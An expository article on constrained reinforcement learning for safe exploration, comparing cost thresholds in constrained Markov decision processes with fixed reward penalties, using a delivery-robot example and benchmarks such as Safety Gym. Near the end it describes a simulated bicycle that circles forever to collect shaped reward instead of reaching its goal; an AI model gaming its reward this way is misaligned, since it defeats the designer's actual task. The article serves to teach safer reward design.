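# Constrained reinforcement learning for safe exploration: constraints compared with reward penalties

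## Safe exploration and the constrained Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trial and error from a numerical reward. Some trials can do harm, as when a robot learning to drive hits somebody. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm while learning. One approach is constrained reinforcement learning, in which the designer measures safety as a cost, separate from the reward, and sets a limit on that cost. The agent then has to earn as much reward as it can within the limit. A simpler approach is to keep a single reward and subtract a penalty from it whenever the agent does something unsafe. How much better the separate limit works than the penalty is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one.

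### Learning by trial and error

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures how good or bad the result is. The environment then moves to a new state, which depends partly on the action and partly on chance. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) defines it as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R(s, a, s′), the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

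A detailed model of a delivery robot would include the robot's position, its battery charge and the people nearby in the state, and make each motor command an action. A simpler model treats a whole trip as one decision. The robot picks a route at the depot and receives a reward when the parcel arrives. The simpler model is enough for most of the arguments about constraints.

A policy π is a rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. The return is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode. If episodes have no natural end, the return usually includes a discount factor γ, a number below 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, which keeps the infinite sum finite. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 percent of its undiscounted value. Both the environment and the policy can be random, so the same policy can produce different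 returns on different runs. The agent aims to maximize the average of these returns, called the expected return J(π).

An agent that knew R and P could compute a good policy without acting. Usually it knows neither, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. In the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, which Achiam uses as an illustration, the agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high returns more likely, and runs the new policy for another batch. The episodes need to vary, because if every episode in a batch earns zero reward, the adjustment is zero and the agent learns nothing. The agent also needs failures, because without another source of knowledge it learns that an action is harmful by taking it.

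### Why the trials are dangerous outside a simulator

A failed trial in a simulator wastes only computing time. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credited simulators with most of the field's successes up to then. They expected training to have to move into the real world because many problems, especially those that involve people, cannot be simulated accurately enough. The case for safe exploration does not depend entirely on this forecast, since engineers who train physical machines had already met the problem.

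Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues (2016), in *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints*, worked with a search-and-rescue rover. Policy-gradient methods need many real trials, some of which endanger the robot or wear it out quickly. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, make the more general point that an ordinary learning agent accepts any short-term loss for the sake of long-term gain, while in robotics a single unsafe action may break the system or harm its surroundings. Physical safeguards are sometimes enough. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post that accompanied the paper by Ray and colleagues, gives the example of a factory arm that flails at random when it starts to learn. The factory can put a barrier around the arm, or cut the power when somebody comes near. No such barrier exists for a system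 that manages a power grid or answers questions about medical emergencies, two of the cases that Ray and colleagues list.

The agent also cannot always see danger coming. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues at Siemens, 2008) illustrates this with a small simulation of a gas turbine. The agent controls the fuel, which ranges from 0 to 1 and can change by up to 0.05 per step. More fuel produces more power, but above 0.5 a damaging hum in the combustion chamber grows with each step. Any step with a reward below −1 counts as fatal. At fuel 0.95 and humming 3, the reward looks excellent at about 3.3. Yet even if the agent then cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the humming climbs to 5.4, 9.2 and 14.7, and the third step brings a reward of about −5.9. Hans and colleagues call a state supercritical if no policy starting there can guarantee to avoid a fatal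 step. Exploration methods that pick some actions at random will occasionally lead the agent into such a state, where learning from the mistake comes too late to guarantee its safety.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is a Markov decision process with two additions. The designer supplies one or more cost functions c_1, …, c_k. Each assigns a number to every step, as the reward function does, but the number measures something to limit: 1 for a collision, say, and 0 otherwise. For each cost the designer also sets a threshold d_i, the highest expected total that is acceptable. Write J_r(π) for the expected return of a policy and J_ci(π) for its expected total of cost i. The problem is then:

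maximize J_r(π) over all policies π,

subject to J_ci(π) ≤ d_i for every i = 1, …, k.

A policy that meets all these inequalities is feasible, and a solution is a feasible policy with the highest return. If the thresholds are so low that no policy is feasible, there is no solution. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a feasible policy exists.

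A constrained MDP does not add reward and cost together, so extra reward cannot make up for exceeding the threshold. A policy already below the threshold gains nothing by reducing its cost further. Ray and colleagues think most safety requirements work this way, in that beyond some point a further reduction no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. J_ci(π) is an expectation, so a feasible policy can still produce an episode with several collisions as long as enough other episodes produce none.

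Suppose the delivery robot serves one address and has two routes to it. The short route crosses a busy square, earns a reward of 10 and causes 0.2 collisions per trip on average. The long route earns 6 and causes no collisions. The operator sets the limit d = 0.05 collisions per trip, or one collision in twenty trips. Always taking the long route is feasible, but always taking the short route causes four times as many collisions as the operator allows.

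The robot can do better by mixing. If it takes the short route with probability p, then

J_r = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p, and J_c = 0.2p.

The constraint 0.2p ≤ 0.05 gives p ≤ 0.25. The return rises with p, so the best feasible policy takes the short route a quarter of the time, for an expected return of 7. Over a thousand trips, a robot following this policy earns about 7,000 and has about 50 collisions. A robot that always took the short route would earn 10,000 and have about 200 collisions.

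An ordinary finite Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. With a constraint, the best policy may need to choose between actions at random, because one deterministic choice may leave part of the allowance unused while the other exceeds it, and only a mixture meets the limit exactly. Kushwaha and colleagues mention the need for randomness in connection with several constraints, but the robot needs it with only one. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) shows that, with M constraints and at least one feasible policy, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. The robot has one constraint and uses one extra action. An operator may dislike that the robot crosses the square on some days only because its allowance permits it, which happens because this kind of constraint limits an average. A limit of 0.05 expected collisions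 on every trip, whichever route is drawn, would rule out the short route and bring the return back down to 6.

The theory behind these calculations is older than its use for safety. Eitan Altman set it out in a 1999 book, with communication networks as the main application. His *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes a kind of contract in which the network guarantees each user limits on delay and on the share of data lost, as long as the user's traffic stays within agreed bounds. A controller that decides which calls to admit and how to route them must manage several such quantities at once. A natural way to formulate the problem is to make one of them the objective and put bounds on the rest.

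For a finite problem with known probabilities, Altman's methods also give an exact solution. They solve for x(s, a) rather than for the policy directly, where x(s, a) is the discounted frequency with which the agent is in state s and takes action a. Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software handles well. (The robot's calculation is the smallest possible case, with frequencies p and 1 − p.) All of this assumes known transition probabilities and costs, which a learning agent does not have when it starts.

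### A safe final policy and a safe training run

A learning agent carries out a sequence of policies π_0, π_1, π_2 and so on, each an adjustment of the one before, and the operator keeps the last. A designer may require only that this last policy be feasible. A stricter requirement is that the agent behave acceptably throughout training, for example that every policy in the sequence be feasible. People often confuse the two requirements. Kushwaha and colleagues do so when they define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as satisfying the constraints during both training and deployment, but then give the formal problem above, which concerns a single policy.

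The CMDP defines which final policy is safe and optimal, but not how an agent should reach it. It separates feasible policies from infeasible ones and selects the best feasible policy. Ray and colleagues note that the framework "does not, by itself, describe ways to evaluate or attain" exploration that satisfies the constraints. To evaluate such exploration, they suggest the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps taken, and so includes every collision during training. Algorithms for attaining it differ in their guarantees. Achiam points out that a common family of constrained methods guarantees feasibility only for the policy to which training converges.

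Suppose the delivery robot does not know the short route's collision rate and takes that route on half of its first hundred trips to find out. It should expect 50 × 0.2 = 10 collisions, or 0.1 per trip, which is twice the threshold. Afterwards it settles on p = 0.25 and stays feasible from then on. Judged only by its final policy, the robot is a complete success, but that standard leaves out the collisions during learning.

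The robot is safe if it never takes the short route, but then it learns nothing about that route. It can learn without breaching the threshold if the operator also knows that no trip can cause more than one collision. The robot can then start at p = 0.05, which is feasible whatever the true rate turns out to be, because even if every short trip caused a collision, the average would be only 0.05 per trip. After a thousand trips it has taken the short route about fifty times, with about ten collisions, and has some evidence for raising p. It learns slowly but stays within the threshold throughout. This depends on prior knowledge that the CMDP did not supply. Hans and colleagues ask for something similar in their turbine: the agent must start in a safe state, and it needs a backup policy that can lead it from a critical state to a safe one.

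### Safety as the possibility of return

Under a rival definition, which needs no cost function, exploration is safe if the agent can always get back. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, start from how people learn. A novice flying a model helicopter lifts it just off the ground and sets it down again, and for a long time keeps it low enough that switching off the engine would do no damage. A skier keeps out of a valley that has no lift. Most exploration algorithms don't include such precautions because their guarantees assume ergodicity, which means that from any state, some policy leads to any other state. This assumption fails if the helicopter can crash, because no policy leads out of the crashed state.

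Moldovan and Abbeel turn the assumption into a requirement. They fix a home state s_0, a safety level δ between 0 and 1, and a random time T at which the operator may recall the agent. An exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy that takes over at T brings the agent home with probability at least δ. This probability averages over both chance and the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works, and the same return policy is used in every environment the agent considers possible. For example, a state may certainly have a way back, but the agent may think the route is equally likely to lead through either of two places, and the wrong choice is fatal. The definition rightly treats going to that state as unsafe.

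They also show that a list of forbidden states or actions cannot define safety. In one of their examples, the same action in the same state is part of both a policy that returns home with probability 0.8 and a policy that ends in a trap with probability 1. Safety depends on what the agent does next and how often, so it is a property of whole policies, and the CMDP also treats it as one.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. They first compute a good return policy and, for every state, a lower bound on the chance of getting home from it. They then look for the policy that explores most while keeping this bound, suitably averaged and corrected for uncertainty, above δ. This is a constrained Markov decision process, which they solve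 by linear programming, citing Altman. The method handled grid worlds of up to 50 by 100 cells. The two definitions therefore differ mainly in what they constrain.

Ray and colleagues reject reversibility as a general definition of safety because it forbids good irreversible actions as well as bad ones, an objection they take from Pecka and Svoboda's overview, *Safe Exploration Techniques for Reinforcement Learning* (2014). Taken literally, the definition would forbid a delivery robot from handing over a parcel, since the robot could not then return to a state in which it still has the parcel. A designer can fix this by leaving the parcel out of the description of "home", the state the robot must be able to return to, but this means deciding which permanent changes count as harm, as the designer would when writing a cost function. The definition can also permit harmful actions. If the state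 records only the robot's own position and condition, a collision that injures a pedestrian counts as safe as long as the robot can still drive back to the depot.

The objection seems right for a general definition, but Ray and colleagues grant that reversibility can be a good rule of thumb in some robotics problems. Those are likely to be problems like the helicopter, where the main thing at risk is the machine itself, and where it is easier to tell whether the machine can still get home than to list all the ways it could break.

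### The 2019 proposal

By 2019 researchers were using many definitions of safety. Some researchers labelled states as unsafe, some required reversibility, some looked for low variance in the return or steady improvement during training, and some tried to learn from data what people want. They also tested their methods in different environments, which made results hard to compare. Ray and colleagues proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the main formalism for safe exploration, and released Safety Gym, a set of test environments.

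They argue that designers should specify safety separately from task performance, and that constraints are a natural way to specify it. They say explicitly that they are not arguing for any particular constrained algorithm. In their own experiments, an algorithm that Achiam had helped to invent did poorly against simpler constrained methods, but their position did not depend on which method won. A bad result for one algorithm therefore does not refute the proposal, but accepting the proposal also gives no assurance that any algorithm an engineer might run is safe.

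The main argument for constraints comes from engineering practice. Engineers make systems safe by identifying hazards, the conditions likely to lead to harm, and keeping the system away from them. At the end of a 2021 thesis, Achiam explains that nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers distinguish losses from hazards, and both from safety requirements, the conditions that must hold before anyone can consider a risk controlled. Such a requirement has the form of a constraint. This analogy is a good reason to state safety as a limit, but a weaker reason to expect a learning agent to stay within it, because engineers also rely on hazard analyses, reviews and tests that no cost function contains.

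The argument against penalties applies to those of fixed size. A designer cannot easily tell in advance which size will produce the desired behaviour, and even the right size does not keep the agent safe during training. Ray and colleagues write that constraints resolve both difficulties if the designer formulates safety as constraints and also attains exploration that satisfies them. The constrained Markov decision process provides the formulation, but whether exploration can satisfy the constraints in practice is an empirical question.

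In a post for a general audience, OpenAI explained that constraints are appealing because they let the designer choose the outcomes and leave the trade-offs to the algorithm. The robot's operator, for example, specifies a collision rate of 0.05 per trip and doesn't have to decide how many deliveries a collision is worth. OpenAI also acknowledged in the post that the field had not yet agreed on the right formalism. By April 2026, Kushwaha and colleagues were describing the CMDP as the prevalent one.

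## How cost functions and thresholds are chosen

In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer chooses the cost functions and thresholds. Safety Gym, the 2019 benchmark by Ray and colleagues, supplies a cost at every step but no constraint or threshold. Ray and colleagues treat the form of the constraint as part of the algorithm and leave the threshold to the system's designer. The designer has to decide which events are unsafe, how to score them, how to add up the scores and how high a total to accept, and each decision changes which policies are feasible.

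### From unsafe events to a cost signal

A robot in Safety Gym has to avoid hazard zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and buttons it should not press. By default, the cost is an indicator, which is 1 on any step when the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster benchmark with a wider range of costs. Some are indicators, such as those for exceeding a speed limit or leaving the permitted area, and others are graded. In one task, a humanoid has to walk under an imaginary low ceiling, and the cost is w · max(0, h − h_max)/δ, where h is the humanoid's height, h_max is the ceiling height, and w and δ are constants. The cost is zero below the ceiling and rises in proportion to the excess height above it. In another task, the cost grows with the square of how far a foot enters a hazard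 zone, so grazing the edge has a much lower cost than landing in the middle.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) chose an indicator cost for *SafeRL-Kit*, a toolkit for autonomous driving, because it carries over between driving tasks without hand-tuning. An indicator total is also easy to read, since 25 means 25 unsafe steps. But a car slightly over the speed limit then incurs the same cost as a car at twice the limit, so an agent that cannot avoid speeding gains nothing by speeding less. A graded cost gives it a reason to slow down, and can rise before an accident happens. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a continuous, forward-looking cost between 0 and 1 for this purpose. However, a graded total is harder to interpret because it is not a count of unsafe steps. Doubling the cost's scale w has the same effect as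 halving the threshold d, so the threshold can't be interpreted without the constants used in the cost.

Even an indicator cost measures time spent in danger, not the number of incidents. A robot that stands in one hazard zone for 25 steps has the same cost as a robot that knocks over 25 vases in passing. How much time a given cost represents depends on the length of a step. In CRAX, a step lasts 0.008 seconds for the simplest robot and 0.05 seconds for a four-legged one, so 25 steps at a cost of 1 amount to 0.2 seconds of unsafe behaviour for the first and 1.25 seconds for the second.

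Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of object, but Ray and colleagues merged these costs into one indicator with one threshold in their experiments. The agent can then break fewer vases and hit more gremlins without increasing its total cost. If the gremlins stood for people, the designer would want a separate threshold for them. However, using several constraints can make the problem harder to solve. McMahan notes in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that with two or more constraints, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard. Policies that may choose actions at random avoid this difficulty as long as every constraint limits an expected total.

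The designer must also decide whether to discount costs. Ray and colleagues add up costs without discounting over episodes of 1,000 steps. Tomilin and colleagues define their constraint with a discount factor, but report undiscounted costs and use those to judge safety. An agent that is unsafe on 2.5 percent of its steps, spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode, has an undiscounted total of 25, but a discounted total of about 2.5 with γ = 0.99. A limit of 25 on the discounted total would let it be unsafe on a quarter of all steps. With the same γ, an unsafe step halfway through the episode counts for less than 1 percent of one at the start. A late collision does as much damage as an early one, so the undiscounted total is the better measure for tasks whose episodes end.

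### The value of d

Ray and colleagues set d = 25 for every robot and every task, which allows an agent to be unsafe on 2.5 percent of its steps on average. They describe thresholds as hyperparameters, settings a person picks before training, and give no reason for choosing 25. CRAX still used 25 as its default seven years later.

A cost threshold that has no effect in one task can keep returns very low in another. In two CRAX tasks at the lowest difficulty, an ordinary algorithm that ignores cost still ends up with a cost below 25, so a threshold of 25 does nothing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tried a uniform threshold of 20 across the tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, and returns fell to near zero for every method in two of them. According to the same paper, researchers usually set a separate threshold for each task,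 scaled to its difficulty.

That practice makes sense for comparing algorithms, since a test that everybody passes or fails is uninformative. It would be a perverse safety policy, though, because it would allow more harm on harder tasks. CRAX similarly bases its speed limits on the speed an unconstrained agent with the same body reaches, not on the speed at which the robot would hurt somebody. The limit equals that agent's speed at the lowest difficulty, and 75 and 50 percent of it at the higher levels. For the four-legged robot, the limits are 2.62, 1.97 and 1.31 metres per second.

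The choice of d also affects how well the agent learns. Tomilin and colleagues trained one constrained algorithm with thresholds of 15, 25 and 35, and found that tightening the limit by 10 reduced reward much more than loosening it by 10 increased it. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) reports that, for an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment, very low planning thresholds restricted exploration so much that learning stagnated, while higher ones made violations rise steeply. A designer whose agent is not learning will be tempted to raise d. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object that a positive threshold therefore mixes specifying the problem with tuning the algorithm. The objection has merit, because once a designer has adjusted d to help the agent learn, d no longer represents what the operator is willing to accept.

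One remedy is to choose the limit after training. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) train a policy that takes the cost budget as an input, so one agent can run under many budgets. The operator can plot return against budget to see how much return would be lost by tightening the limit, but must still decide how much harm is acceptable.

### What an expectation hides

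Suppose one policy is unsafe on 25 randomly scattered steps of every 1,000-step episode. A second policy is safe throughout 39 episodes out of 40 and unsafe on all 1,000 steps of the other. Both have an average cost of 25 per episode, so both are feasible at d = 25, and a constraint on the expected total does not distinguish between them.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) catalogues seven common forms of constraint, which differ mainly in whether they limit a total or each step, and whether the limit holds on average or with probability 1. A chance constraint limits the probability that C, the total cost of an episode, exceeds some budget. An almost-sure constraint requires C to stay within the budget with probability 1. A state-wise constraint applies at every step or in every state. A constraint on conditional value at risk,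 which is not among the seven, limits the average of C over a chosen worst fraction of episodes. A constraint can also limit the highest value of c_t, the cost at step t, in an episode.

| Form of constraint | Condition in this example | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | average of C at most 25 | 25: feasible | 25: feasible |
| Chance constraint | probability that C exceeds 25 at most 0.01 | 0: feasible | 0.025: infeasible |
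| Conditional value at risk | average of C over the worst 5% of episodes at most 25 | 25: feasible | 500: infeasible |
| Almost-sure limit | C at most 25 with probability 1 | feasible | infeasible |
| State-wise limit on the average | average cost at each time step at most 0.025 | 0.025: feasible | 0.025: feasible |
| Worst moment | highest c_t at most 0 | 1: infeasible | 1: infeasible |

The erratic policy satisfies the state-wise limit on the average because that limit still averages the cost at each time step over episodes. A limit on the expected cost in each state would rule the policy out if the bad episode passed through states that don't occur in other episodes, such as those in a room layout that the agent handles badly.

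Which policy is safer depends on how much harm a single unsafe step does. One of the seven forms, the joint chance constraint, limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. If the limit is 5 percent, the erratic policy satisfies it, because only 2.5 percent of its episodes contain an unsafe state. The steady policy violates it, because all of its episodes do. This is the right result if an unsafe step means falling off a cliff, since the erratic policy would lose one robot in forty and the steady policy would lose all of them. If an unsafe step means driving slightly too fast for a moment, the steady policy is better.

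The problem with averages also shows up in trained agents. Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared two versions of their algorithm on a task in which a wheeled robot drives to goals among hazards. The version with an ordinary expected-cost constraint kept its mean cost just below the budget, but individual episodes often exceeded it, sometimes reaching more than double the budget. The other version penalized only the cost above the budget, using the average of max(C − d, 0). (This quantity is 0 for the steady policy and about 24 for the erratic one.) This version's average excess was almost zero, with a fairly small loss of return.

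Some of these forms are closely related. The expected number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the probability of having at least one, so a designer who wants that probability to be at most 5 percent can set d = 0.05 in an ordinary constrained Markov decision process. This is safe but may be far too strict, because a single long incident counts as many unsafe steps. An almost-sure budget is equivalent to a limit at every step. Costs are never negative, so the total stays within 25 exactly when no step costs more than what remains of the 25. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly turns a budget into a limit for each action, computed from the remaining budget and time.

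Most of the differences between these constraints disappear when the threshold is zero. If costs are never negative, their expected total can be zero only if every cost is zero with probability 1. The same policies therefore satisfy a limit of zero on the expected total, on the total with probability 1, or on the worst cost at any single step.

The main advantage of the expected total is that linear programming can handle it when the transition probabilities are known. For the other forms McMahan describes, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard in general. For finite problems, his algorithm avoids this difficulty by allowing the policy to exceed the limit by at most a chosen ε. It runs in polynomial time and finds a policy at least as good as the best feasible one.

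### Which form suits which hazard

The expected total suits harms that add up and average out. *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, a second paper by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, recommends limits on whole episodes for energy consumption and the overuse of resources, and limits at every step for avoiding accidents and damage. Wagner and colleagues make much the same distinction, and give the example of a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out. An expected total suits a fleet's electricity bill, but this robot needs an almost-sure limit on the total energy it uses, because charge left over yesterday doesn't help if the battery runs flat today. If the robot can recharge on the way, the limit must also hold for the running total at every moment, which McMahan calls an anytime constraint.

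Chance constraints fit cases where luck has a large effect on the outcome and the operator can state a tolerable probability of failure. *Safety by Design* (2026) applies one to repeated single decisions, requiring the actual cost in each round to stay below a limit with a chosen confidence. Actions affect both the average cost and its variability, so two actions with the same average cost can differ in safety. Conditional value at risk is better when the size of a bad outcome matters as well as its probability, because a chance constraint treats totals of 26 and 1,000 alike when both exceed the limit.

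The stricter forms can make an agent too cautious if every step has a cost, as with fuel. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several algorithms on tasks in which the agent must reach a goal at low cost. It describes two methods, one almost-sure and one using conditional value at risk, as effective for avoiding unsafe regions, where only a few states trigger the constraint. When every state had a cost, both methods became so cautious that they often failed to reach the goal.

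A limit on the highest cost at any moment suits quantities such as pressure, temperature or grip force, where a single extreme value can do damage that many moderate ones don't. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The cost must be graded, because the highest value of an indicator is always 0 or 1. A peak limit is also harder to optimize. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove that the standard approach of adjusting a weight on the cost may miss the best policy, even in a process with two states. They compute a version of the limit that averages over possible next states, so it matches the true worst case only if the environment is deterministic.

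### Why driving researchers want a threshold of zero

A self-driving car that collides on 2.5 percent of its steps is unacceptable, and it is hard to name any positive number of collisions per trip that would be acceptable. In *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang and colleagues argue that any inadmissible behaviour by such a car leads to catastrophic failure, so the agent should keep its total cost at zero as far as possible. In their more realistic simulator, the cost is 1 if the car hits something or leaves the road. Wagner and colleagues extend the argument to every task where any cost means catastrophe. They argue that no amount of cost is acceptable in these tasks, and that a positive threshold "explicitly permits a certain level of unsafety".

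In practice, the algorithms in *SafeRL-Kit* ran with limits of 0.02 or 0.1 rather than zero. According to the group's second paper, when d is close to zero and an episode lasts thousands of steps, almost any policy violates the constraint somewhere, and the algorithm cannot easily identify which action caused the violation. The agent then often stops improving or exceeds the limit anyway.

The second paper therefore applies a limit of δ = 0.1 to the discounted cost that the agent expects from each state onwards. An action that is certain to cause a collision T steps later adds γ^T to that expected cost. With γ = 0.99, a certain collision 100 steps away adds 0.37, which exceeds the limit and rules the action out. However, an action with up to about a 27 percent chance of causing a collision 100 steps away stays within the limit. A limit of 0.1 is therefore workable for an algorithm designed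 to prevent all collisions, but it does not guarantee that none will occur.

Wagner and colleagues require zero cost only of the final policy, and assume that training happens in a simulator or another setting where accidents do no harm. Safe exploration would require zero cost from the first step of training, when the agent does not yet know what causes collisions.

### Where a defensible threshold comes from

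Research on algorithms offers little guidance on setting a threshold. Ray and colleagues cite NASA's safety requirements and a textbook on the reliability of safety-critical systems to support the idea that safety means avoiding hazards, but they don't take any numbers from either. The delivery robot example from the previous section shows how an operator can still derive a threshold from outside the learning problem.

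Suppose an engineering standard or a contract allows at most one injury in 10,000 trips, and one in 20 recorded collisions injured somebody. The operator can then accept 20 collisions in 10,000 trips, so d = 0.002 per trip. This is much stricter than the 0.05 assumed earlier, and the robot can now take the short route on only one trip in a hundred. The calculation depends on the injury rate per collision, which may differ for a robot heavier or faster than those in the records.

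The threshold can also be based on measured human performance. If human couriers on the same streets have one collision in 500 trips, the threshold is again 0.002. For a fair comparison, the operator must count the same events for both, including minor bumps that a courier would not report but a robot's sensors would record. Verifying a low threshold takes many trips. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.002, the operator needs about 1,500 trips in a row without a collision.

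Law often supplies a different kind of limit. A speed limit, for example, is a state-wise constraint with a numerical threshold. One of the seven forms in the survey by Wachi and colleagues lets the threshold vary over time, which covers a speed limit that changes along the road. But traffic law does not state an acceptable number of collisions, so the operator must still choose a limit on expected harm.

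### When no policy is feasible

A threshold that comes from outside the problem may be impossible to meet. Tomilin and colleagues point out that pedestrians are unpredictable and sensors imperfect, so a self-driving car sometimes cannot be perfectly safe. If even the long route caused 0.01 collisions per trip, no mixture of routes would meet a limit of 0.002, so the constrained problem would have no solution.

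An operator can check for this before training if a cautious policy is available. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the learner knows a policy whose costs are strictly below every threshold, but not how far below. The learner runs this policy repeatedly and averages its costs. It stops when each average is below its threshold by more than a margin for sampling error, which shrinks as episodes accumulate. If this never happens, either the policy or a threshold is wrong.

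Wagner and colleagues propose an algorithm that seeks zero cost, or the lowest attainable cost if zero is impossible. Each update must achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction possible in one small step, and can use the rest of the step to increase reward. They prove that, in a finite problem, an idealized version converges to the lowest cost any policy can attain, and to the highest return among policies with that cost.

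This fallback seems reasonable but gives cost absolute priority. It selects a policy with 0.0100 collisions per trip and a return of 6 over one with 0.0101 collisions and a return of 60. It also produces a policy even when that policy is not safe enough to use. An operator who finds the threshold infeasible should first consider changing the problem, for example with a slower robot or a route closed to pedestrians, and should keep the option of not running the robot. If the model omits the action of staying in the depot, a feasible threshold can look infeasible.

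### Saturation and the comparison with several objectives

Multi-objective reinforcement learning treats safety as a second objective instead of setting a threshold. It keeps reward and cost separate, as a constrained problem does, but searches for policies that cannot improve on one without doing worse on the other. For the delivery robot, every mixture of the two routes is such a policy, so someone then has to choose among them. In a constrained problem, they make that choice in advance by setting the threshold.

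Ray and colleagues acknowledge that constrained and multi-objective reinforcement learning are closely related, and that their argument for separating safety from task performance supports both. They prefer constraints because a threshold can mark the point below which reducing cost further no longer matters, and multi-objective learning has no standard equivalent.

The argument works well for quantities that are only indirectly connected with harm. A motor that overheats at 90 degrees is not meaningfully safer at 50 than at 60, and a robot is not meaningfully safer passing a wall at two metres than at one. The argument works badly for harms that can be counted, such as collisions, because going from 50 to 49 prevents one collision, just as going from 200 to 199 does. Ray and colleagues make a similar point when they explain that they measure all costs during training, not only the excess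 over the threshold, because equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. A threshold on collisions therefore marks how much harm the operator has decided to tolerate, and reducing collisions further is still an improvement.

Constraints and reward penalties can also be combined. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* pursues several objectives while keeping costs below their thresholds. An operator could similarly cap collisions at 0.05 per trip and subtract a penalty from the robot's reward for each one, so that the robot still gains by avoiding collisions when its rate is already below the cap.

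### Does a threshold permit harm?

Critics correctly object that a threshold permits harm up to d, but whether this counts against constraints depends on the alternative. If zero expected harm is attainable, the designer can set d = 0, so the objection applies only to the choice of d. If it is not attainable, any robot that leaves the depot will cause some expected harm. A penalty in the reward also leads to some collision rate, but the operator learns that rate only after training. With a threshold, the designer states the permitted rate in advance, so a regulator or the people who use the square can dispute it.

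Part of the objection still holds: an optimizer tends to use up its allowance, as the delivery robot does. CRAX reports a similar result for trained agents. On two tasks with a limit of 25, a constrained version of the standard algorithm PPO used most of the allowance, while a constrained version of another algorithm, SAC, settled at costs of 5.4 and 0.4 and earned less reward. Constrained PPO did better by the standard of the constrained problem. A good algorithm will therefore probably come close to the limit, even if the operator set d as a worst case and expected actual harm to usually be far lower.

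## The case against a fixed penalty in the reward

Penalizing unsafe events in the reward, rather than setting a limit on them, is still normal practice. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes penalties as the almost universal way to discourage a behavior in standard reinforcement learning. According to *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a paper on robots that learn to walk, most work uses fixed reward weights tuned beforehand.

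### Two meanings of reward shaping

Researchers use "reward shaping" to mean either a hint that helps the agent learn faster and should not change which policy is best, or a penalty meant to change which policy is best. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), for example, uses the term in the second sense, for choosing a fixed penalty weight.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are harmless. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

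F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They proved that this addition preserves the optimal policy, and that any other addition may change it unless the designer knows more about the decision process.

Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that has to pass through a row of four places to reach a goal. The last move has a reward of 100 and every other move has a reward of −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now has a reward of 2 and a move back still has −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it gets more reward by looping forever than by finishing. This happened in a 1998 experiment, where a simulated bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the designer instead gives the four places potentials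 of 0, 3, 6 and 9, each move back loses the 3 that the move forward gained. Going forward and back then has a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

The potentials along any path cancel, except those at the two ends. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) shows that the addition therefore shifts the expected discounted return of every policy by the same constant, so it is useless as a safety limit. If the designer gives the busy square a potential of −100, the delivery robot loses 100 when it enters the square and gets 100 back when it leaves, so the short route still has the higher return.

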